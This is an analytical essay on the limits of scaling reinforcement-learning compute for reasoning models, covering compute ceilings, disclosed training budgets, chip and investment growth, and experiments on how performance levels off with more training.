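At $s$ = 0.1 this is 1.8. At $s$ = 0.2, the ratio Erdil estimated for R1, it is 2.5. As $s$ grows well beyond 1, it approaches 10, because reasoning training then makes up nearly all of the total.

A training budget that grows fourfold a year covers the 9% increase in about three weeks. It takes about 15 months to cover the increase from parity, and close to 20 months to cover each tenfold step once reasoning training dominates the budget. OpenAI made its tenfold step from o1 to o3 in four months. A company could still make one more large jump by moving chips away from other work or raising money faster than usual, but it could not repeat that every few months.

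These calculations leave out the compute used for experiments. A developer may have to run many trials to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and Josh You warned that developing a reasoning model might take far more compute than its main training run. If experimental compute grew along with the training run, the early scale-ups used more compute than the calculations suggest, and developers would reach the limits of their compute budgets sooner.

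### From slower compute growth to slower doubling

The expectation that slower growth in compute would slow progress came from charts published by OpenAI and DeepSeek, in which accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly the same number of points for each tenfold increase in reasoning training. If task length responded in a similar way, doubling a fixed number of times per tenfold increase, then a fall in growth from 3.0 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6 would remove four-fifths of the doublings that reasoning training had been adding each year. Pre-training, better methods and longer reasoning would contribute as much as before.

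Josh You cautiously concluded that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" once their compute grows no faster than everything else. TechRepublic reported the argument under a more definite headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025).

The original article also gave reasons the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Growth might stall before it reached the ceiling if developers could not find or generate enough varied, hard problems to train on. Skills learned on mathematics and code might also not carry over to other work. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains from reasoning models so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. Researchers at OpenAI were confident of further improvement, and Josh You thought o3 was very likely below the ceiling in both compute and ability.

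Greenblatt also expected reinforcement learning to catch up with the available compute "pretty soon", but thought the supply of training problems was limiting it at the time. Growth would slow for lack of labour if people had to build those problems largely by hand, but could continue until the chips ran out if AI systems could generate them. He listed whether progress would slow substantially after that as an open question. By August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he had added that diminishing returns from reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained model might also cause a slowdown.

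Others applied the argument to METR's trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (Jurkovic, 2025) extended the seven-month and four-month doubling times towards 2030. The faster line reached tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027, and the slower one by the end of 2029. Jurkovic expected future models to stay closer to the faster line. A reader replied that the recent acceleration was plausibly just reasoning training catching up with pre-training. If the acceleration stopped soon, it would only have moved the old trend forward once, by less than a year.

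A year of four-month doublings produces 3 doublings, against 1.7 at the seven-month pace. The extra 1.3 would have taken nine months at the old pace, so once growth returns to that pace, the trend stays nine months ahead of the old line. Two years of fast doubling would put it 18 months ahead. The shift is therefore "less than a year" only if the fast phase lasted no more than about 16 months, and METR's data suggest that it may have already lasted longer than that by the end of 2025.

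A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, made the most specific forecast. It appeared just after METR's January revision and put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. It predicted that progress would start to slow in 2026 and that the doubling time would return fully to seven months in 2027, because reinforcement learning probably could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than another year. Two years of doubling twice as fast would leave AI systems two years ahead of the old trend, with time horizons about ten times as long as that trend implied.

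The post also pointed out that growth in task length had sped up without a matching acceleration in total spending on compute, which makes the forecast less secure. This implies that progress depends less on the size of the budget than people had believed. After reasoning training, another new method could bring a large gain just as cheaply. The post also allowed that AI tools could speed up research inside the companies and shorten the doubling time further.

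None of these forecasts could be tested on the data that prompted them. As the commenter who compared chip speeds pointed out, a trend line through 2025 includes models from before and after reasoning training became a major cost, so it gives little information about the slope afterward. That slope would begin to show only in models from 2026 and 2027.

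## How close did reasoning training come to the limit, and how fast is the limit rising?

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it gave the first public sign that reasoning training had caught up with pre-training. It presented a chart of the training compute for recent Grok models, in which Grok 4 used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The launch came a month before the earliest catch-up date calculated from R1 and o3.

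### The share of reasoning training

According to xAI, Grok 4 also had ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Grok 3 had come out less than five months earlier. The claim that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months had been based only on o1 and o3, and xAI's figures are a second example of that pace.

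It is unclear whether the chart measures FLOP or chip time. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and at 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would use half as many FLOP as pre-training in the same chip time. xAI also presented the chart at a product launch, where it was advertising how much reinforcement learning it had done.

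OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep this split confidential. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord judged from indirect evidence in November 2025 that none of the three had quite reached parity but that they were probably not far off. For example, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on two benchmarks. The gap between o1 and o3 is similar, and o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, so GPT-5 may have had another tenfold increase. But better training methods could have produced the same gap with less compute.

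OpenAI seems to have added all this training to a pre-trained model that hardly changed. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's own figures for pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after pre-training, are consistent with this for o1 and o3. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the loss as 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

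With a fixed base model, the share depends only on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI added. Ord put pre-training at about $10^{25}$ FLOP and supposed, for illustration, that o3's reinforcement learning used a tenth of that. Another tenfold increase would make GPT-5's reinforcement learning equal to its pre-training. If o3 had instead used ten times Erdil's estimate for R1 ($6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP), the same increase would give GPT-5 six times as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. OpenAI could therefore have reached parity by August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but the available evidence is not enough to tell whether it did.

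Matching the compute of an older base model is also easier than reaching the compute frontier. Even the higher figure for GPT-5, $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is below the $10^{26}$ that the 2025 forecast took as the frontier. A developer can therefore devote a large share of a run's compute to reasoning training and still have room to enlarge the whole run.

The coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute for reinforcement learning than its base model had used for pre-training, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by Digital Applied, a marketing and technology agency. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. Digital Applied concluded that leading developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Cursor's disclosure can't support that conclusion, because a company that specialises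 in coding may start from a base model trained with much less compute than one OpenAI or Anthropic would use.

DeepSeek has the clearest numbers of any Chinese developer. Based on its chip-hours, R1's reinforcement learning used only about 5% as much compute as pre-training. But R1 came out before the rapid expansion, so this figure is weak evidence about the Chinese models of 2026.

Anthropic may have expanded reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In a late 2026 post on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist compared each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggested that both companies sped up because they began large-scale reinforcement learning, a year apart. If so, they would also reach their compute ceilings at different times,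 and any slowdown at the frontier would be spread out. Nostalgebraist inferred the cause from the timing of the gains and gave no compute figures.

Reasoning training's share is even harder to guess for late 2026, because pre-training has begun to improve quickly again. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported METR's estimate that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If some of that improvement came from larger pre-training runs, reasoning training could have kept growing while its share fell.

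### Anthropic's figure for total compute

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pre-training losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development partly by pre-training loss. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which bears directly on the forecast.

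Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many Claude models had taken far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and that outsiders usually overestimate the amount, in posts that 机器之心 reported alongside Kaplan's article. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure. It is therefore also an upper limit on reasoning training. If a Claude model under $10^{26}$ FLOP split its compute equally between pretraining and reasoning training, its reasoning training took less than $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

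Kaplan's explanation was that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan even thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run passing $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anthropic had a reason to publicise this. Laws in California and New York use $10^{26}$ FLOP as the threshold for frontier models, and the company has been arguing since June 2026 for a threshold of $10^{25}$.

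The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of the compute behind Claude models, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models used $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100 chips, but he now halved the number of chips. Part of the difference may come from the units, because an 8-bit operation takes less chip time than a 16-bit one and Nesov did not know which kind Anthropic had counted.

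### What this does to the 2025 forecast

If the frontier in the May 2025 argument continues to grow fourfold a year, it reaches about $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in December 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models were at least a factor of 14 below it, although they competed with the best models in the world.

In the central version of the forecast, reasoning training reaches the frontier around December 2025, at about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Reasoning training for most of the 2026 Claude models can't have come near that level, since their entire training used less than a third of it. The disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic's reasoning training grew more slowly than tenfold every four months, or came to make up most of a much smaller total and stopped growing fast sooner.

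Under the second possibility, reasoning training would reach the limit sooner. Suppose a developer trains its models with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and is willing to spend half of that on reasoning training. If reasoning compute started at Erdil's estimate for R1 in January 2025 and grew tenfold every four months, it would reach that amount in six and a half months, by late July. That is close to the date of xAI's chart.

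But the forecast treated the largest recent training run as the limit, and developers can raise that limit by choosing to use their chips for a larger run. If they were training well below what their chips allowed, reasoning training still had some room to grow after it reached parity.

### The largest possible run and the run a developer chooses

The amount of slack depends on how many chips a company has. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) used that figure and the likely mix of chips to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated a million or more for Anthropic, relying partly on an internal OpenAI memo about its competitor.

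If an H100 runs at 30% of its full speed, as assumed for DeepSeek's similar chips, in 90 days it does

$$10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would then occupy about 43,000 chips for 90 days, which is 4% of a fleet of one million chips and 2.5% of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI's whole fleet could do about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in that time if the company stopped serving customers and if chips at scattered sites could work efficiently on one model.

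At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range Epoch AI uses in its estimates, the run would cost $140 million to $280 million. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI used in its breakdown of company spending. One such run would have cost 3% to 7% of that.

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on answering users, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments and models that OpenAI never released. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for the final training run may itself depend on a growing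 supply of chips.

A larger run also has drawbacks besides its price. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, pointed out that a long run can't use methods discovered after it starts, so developers have a reason to keep runs short when methods are improving quickly. A larger model also costs more per use and slows reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought this was why OpenAI had probably not trained GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, very effectively with reinforcement learning.

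Customers compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest technology companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital investment, but were not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

There is therefore slack, but it would not last long at the early pace of growth. Giving one run a fifth of a million-chip fleet for 90 days would provide about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, five times the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. Reasoning training that grew tenfold every four months would use up that slack in less than three months. Kaplan's figure changes what the ceiling consists of much more than how long very fast growth could have continued.

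### How fast the available compute is growing

Once reasoning training reaches the limit, its growth depends on how fast developers acquire chips and how many they use for training. Most current growth figures come from Epoch AI, including those in *AI scaling*, its running list of findings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles data on more than 500 systems and covers a longer period.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Basis |
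|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data-centre power | about 3 times | 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI disclosure |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4 times | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to 2026 | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | to 2026 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | since August 2024 | Epoch AI estimate |
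| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 times | since 2024 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2019 to 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | 2025 to 2026 | Company accounts and guidance |

The fourfold growth assumed in the 2025 forecast has fit the computing capacity of the two leading companies well, but not the size of Anthropic's training runs. By late 2026, there was no sign that the two companies' purchases of computing had slowed sharply. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

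Worldwide capacity is growing more slowly. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. The supply of Google's chips was still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

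These figures may understate the gains for reasoning training, because generating attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering users. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those gains carry over to training, the number of attempts a developer can generate is rising faster than the FLOP it has available.

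### What could slow it down

OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown the industry because they started with a small part of it. Epoch AI estimated that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute grow fourfold a year while the total supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. At the 2.5-fold annual growth of recent chip sales, a tenfold increase in compute takes 30 months, compared with 20 months at fourfold growth.

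Chip manufacturing is one constraint on the supply of computing power. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Production of the processors themselves was not a bottleneck, but it could become one. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that AI chips already used about 15% of chip-making capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before they fill the existing factories. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip improves 1.6-fold, the number of chips grows about 1.6-fold a year, and three doublings would take a little over four years. This calculation is rough because each newer chip can use more factory capacity, but it agrees with Greenblatt's expectation that compute growth would slow by around 2029.

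Data centres also need buildings and electricity. Installing delivered chips takes from a few weeks to three months, but the large expansions that Anthropic agreed with Amazon and Google in 2026 will come into service over several years. Anthropic avoided some of the wait by renting xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Such a deal raises one company's limit within months without adding chips to the world's supply. OpenAI forecasts internally that its power capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity would be growing 2.5-fold annually instead of threefold.

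Money may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, within 1% of Epoch AI's earlier projection. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and already took up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers could no longer take a larger share, investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, even with chips becoming cheaper. It thought this feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

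Neither Epoch AI nor Greenblatt expected progress to stop when this happens. Constant investment would keep adding chips for years, and Greenblatt expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did. On those estimates, the overall supply of compute would slow AI progress only in the early 2030s, whereas the end of reasoning training's catch-up should already have slowed it by 2026.

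## How much capability does more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

The compute used for reasoning training cannot keep growing tenfold every few months, but how much that matters depends on how much capability the extra compute would have added. Developers do not publish full training curves for their best models, so estimates rest on a few charts from OpenAI and on smaller experiments with open models.

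### Ord's exchange rate

Ord began with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute over about two orders of magnitude. Using 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reasoning training raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

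The 10,000 figure is rounded and very sensitive to the slope. A rise of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or a factor of 7,400 for 60 points. At 20 points per tenfold increase, a factor of 1,000 would be enough.

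Ord checked the ratio by comparing successive models. If reinforcement-learning compute is worth half as much per order of magnitude as inference compute, a tenfold increase should cut the reasoning tokens needed for a given score to about a third. That matches the threefold reduction from o1 to o3. The similar reduction from o3 to GPT-5 supports the ratio only if GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o3, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

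The inference side of the ratio has more support. With more inference compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on AIME rose at nearly the same rate, as did those of several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Ord acknowledged that for some other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

Ord's best-known estimate is that a gain the size of a GPT generation takes a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, and two older studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match 100 times more training. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, the 1,000-fold increase (three orders of magnitude) becomes a millionfold increase (six).

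Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had already scaled up reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

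The millionfold figure is much less reliable than the comparison it comes from. One of the older studies was about programs that play board games. If reinforcement learning took 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would fall from a million to about 32,000.

### How much depends on the slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with Ord that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, longer reasoning often seems a more efficient use of compute than more training. But Epoch AI found the evidence for the slope thin. Ord had estimated it from a few points, OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and outsiders do not know the details of the training.

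Ord partly dealt with the missing numbers by using a later version of the o1 charts, which shows the relative scale and confirms that each chart covers a factor of about 100. The small number of points and the unknown method remain problems.

Epoch AI's stronger objection was that the slope depends on the training algorithm. It pointed to an experiment in which one recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would make reinforcement learning as effective as inference, cutting the factors of 10,000 and a million to 100 and 1,000. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so Epoch AI offered it only as an illustration. It also thought that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that better tasks and algorithms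 had probably steepened the slope since.

The exchange rate also applies only to models that have already learned to reason. Epoch AI noted that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord had similarly found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its predecessor with the same length of reasoning, but could make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, which produced most of the gain.

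In a comment on Ord's LessWrong post *How well does RL scale*, one reader expected the next three orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning to bring at least as much benefit as the last three, mainly by making longer reasoning useful. Ord replied that this was close to the original point, since users would have to pay for the longer reasoning every time. Neither thought that reinforcement learning had stopped working. But if its main benefit is to make long reasoning productive, slower growth in training would also limit what developers can gain from inference.

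### A curve that levels off

The experiment Epoch AI cited comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that they trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They kept back another 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. They then fitted the share of correct answers with

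$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, $R$ is the share of correct answers at that point, and $R_0$ is the share before this training begins. $A$ is the performance asymptote, the share that the recipe approaches but does not pass. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises and then levels off. METR's success curve has the same S-shape, except that it falls as tasks get longer.

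In an invented example, a recipe has $R_0$ = 0.2, $A$ = 0.6 and $B$ = 1. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the denominator is 2, so the model gets half of the possible 0.4 and scores 0.40. With ten times as much compute the denominator falls to 1.1 and the score is 0.56. With 100 times as much it is 1.01, and the score is just under 0.60. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second only 3. The tenfold increase leading up to $C_{\text{mid}}$ also adds 16 points, so a straight line through the scores at 0.1, 1 and 10 times $C_{\text{mid}}$, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would predict 0.73 at 100 times $C_{\text{mid}}$, well above the recipe's limit of 0.60.

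Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL. They used it to train the 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted an S-curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed the prediction closely. They did the same with Scout, a larger Llama 4 model from Meta, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. For the 100,000-hour run, the S-curve had an asymptote of 64.5%, whereas a power law, the usual form for pre-training, fitted to the same data implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

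The table shows fitted values for four ScaleRL runs. The last column, calculated from $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$, gives the GPU-hours needed for 90% of the total gain.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours | $B$ | Asymptote $A$ | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 8,000 |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 36,000 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 40,000 |
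| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 16,000 |

The 100,000-hour run used the larger batches. By these values, it had made 93% of its total possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so running it ten times longer could have added at most the remaining 2%.

Starting with a better model raised the asymptote more than longer training could. Scout's asymptote is ten points above the standard run's, and Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Allowing longer attempts raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, but training took more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway mark. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave asymptotes within about two points of each other, so both differences are probably real.

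Most changes to the training method affected how fast a run approached its asymptote, but a few moved the asymptote itself. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised the asymptote from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. Some methods that scored higher at first ended up with lower scores. These results support Epoch AI's view that returns depend heavily on the algorithm, but they also show diminishing returns with every algorithm Khatri and colleagues tried.

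Gains levelled off much sooner than in OpenAI's charts. The standard ScaleRL run needed only about ten times more compute to go from 10% of its total gain to 90%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 kept improving over four orders of magnitude of compute. The tests and models were different, so the two are hard to compare directly. Khatri and colleagues also kept the model and the problem set fixed. If OpenAI kept adding harder problems during training, its sustained improvement reflects the new problems as well as the additional compute.

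### The asymptote and the compute ceiling

The compute ceiling slows the growth of reasoning training, while a performance asymptote limits what that training can achieve on any budget. A developer might reach either one first. If it reached the compute ceiling while its training recipe was still on the steep part of its curve, its models would keep improving, but more slowly. More chips would do almost nothing for a recipe near its asymptote.

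In the invented example, increasing compute from $C_{\text{mid}}$ to ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds 16 points. That increase takes four months at the early pace of reasoning training and about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year, so the ceiling delays the gain by about 16 months. Beyond ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, fewer than 4 points remain, however fast compute grows. The ceiling therefore matters most when the recipe is still far from its asymptote.

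Each fitted asymptote applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Leading developers keep changing all three, so their results can follow a series of curves, with a new one beginning as the last starts to flatten. Khatri and colleagues did not test how high performance could go across such a series.

### Straight line or S-curve?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well the S-curve, which they call log-sigmoid, predicts later training compared with a simpler log-linear law:

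$$R = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

In this version, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, without limit. The slope is $b$, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Meta reported gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

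Over the first 200 steps the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the S-curve predicted it better. Both laws predicted results reliably on mathematics tests, but much less reliably on coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that each law is a good approximation over a short enough range. A close fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence about where the run will end.

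The fitted asymptotes were particularly unstable. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the mixed run's asymptote was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the mathematics-only run, the asymptote on one mathematics test reached 100%, the highest value they allowed. They warned against treating such values as long-run limits.

Converted to points gained per tenfold increase in compute, the slopes on the 2024 AIME problems are 13 for the mathematics-only run and 22 for the mixed run. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, 15 to 17 points, falls between them. A 60-point gain would take about 40,000 times more compute at the lower slope and about 550 times more at the higher one, although the two runs shared a base model and an algorithm and differed only in their training problems. A factor of 10,000 is therefore a reasonable summary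 of OpenAI's early charts, but a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning necessarily needs.

Neither set of experiments supports forecasts far beyond the fitted range. The longest successful extrapolation, for Scout, covered a 2.8-fold increase in compute, or about nine months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Ord's millionfold scale-up would extend a line six orders of magnitude beyond the four it covers.

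Cheng and colleagues also found that the mathematics-only run raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at AIME 2024 problems from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 at least once, and the trained version solved only 25. Most of the improvement came from making occasional successes more frequent. On BoxNet, however, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

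METR's time horizon would increase with both kinds of improvement, because it depends on how often individual attempts succeed. A model that completes a four-hour task 60% of the time instead of 10% has a longer horizon even if it has learned no new method.

### Running short of problems to learn from

Even with unlimited chips, a developer needs problems whose answers a program can check and that the model gets right sometimes but not always. If the model tries a problem 16 times and every attempt gets the same mark, it learns nothing. This happens 85% of the time when the model's success rate on the problem is 1% or 99%, but almost never when it is 50%. As the model improves, its old problems become too easy, and it needs harder ones.

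Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of attempts raised the asymptote. One pass through their training set took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000-hour run was equivalent to about ten passes. Some of the levelling-off in their curves may therefore come from a shrinking supply of useful problems, in which case the data partly sets the asymptote.

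The runs by Cheng and colleagues suggest that adding new training problems can improve a model as much as a large increase in compute. After 200 steps, the model trained only on mathematics scored 33% on AIME 2024, while the model also trained on 5,000 coding problems scored 46%. According to the line fitted to the mathematics-only model, it would have needed about ten times as much compute to gain those 13 points. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

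Developers buy many of the problems they use to train models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. Some environments teach models to navigate a web browser, and others teach them to build financial models in Excel. Patel took the size of this effort as a sign that models could not yet learn on the job as people do, since otherwise there would be no point in preparing them separately for each skill.

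Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* argued against expecting better environments to bring a sudden jump in ability. Some people had hoped for one because they thought companies had so far scaled up compute with poor data. The paper argued that better environments had probably driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included them. On that view, developers need a steady supply of better tasks just to keep up the recent pace.

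A commenter on Ord's post was more hopeful, arguing that adding compute was cheaper than writing new problems in the early years, so models may have trained too much on too few problems. As compute becomes the larger cost, developers should spend relatively more on problems, and each tenfold increase in compute should then add more capability. The commenter guessed that matching a given pre-training scale-up would take 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. Under the commenter's guess, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, instead of a million times more.

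### Longer tasks make each attempt dearer

The second limit comes from the length of the tasks. A model can learn from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong mark, it has to finish the whole attempt first. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training. A right-or-wrong mark offers at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. Spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token.

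Attempts at METR's tasks are much longer. Ord guessed that o3 might write a million tokens on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which would leave at most a millionth of a bit of information per token. He stressed that these figures are upper limits on the available information and do not measure how much a model learns. Marks for partial success would provide more information, and a mark on a useful task may be worth more than the exact wording of a random web page.

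A constant shortage of information would shift the whole curve towards higher compute without making it less steep, as the commenter who questioned Ord's slope also pointed out. The curve flattens only if attempts get longer as training continues. Ord replied that this had happened with R1, whose attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 rounds. When length rises in proportion to the number of rounds, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more rounds. If the score depends on the number of rounds, this alone halves the slope.

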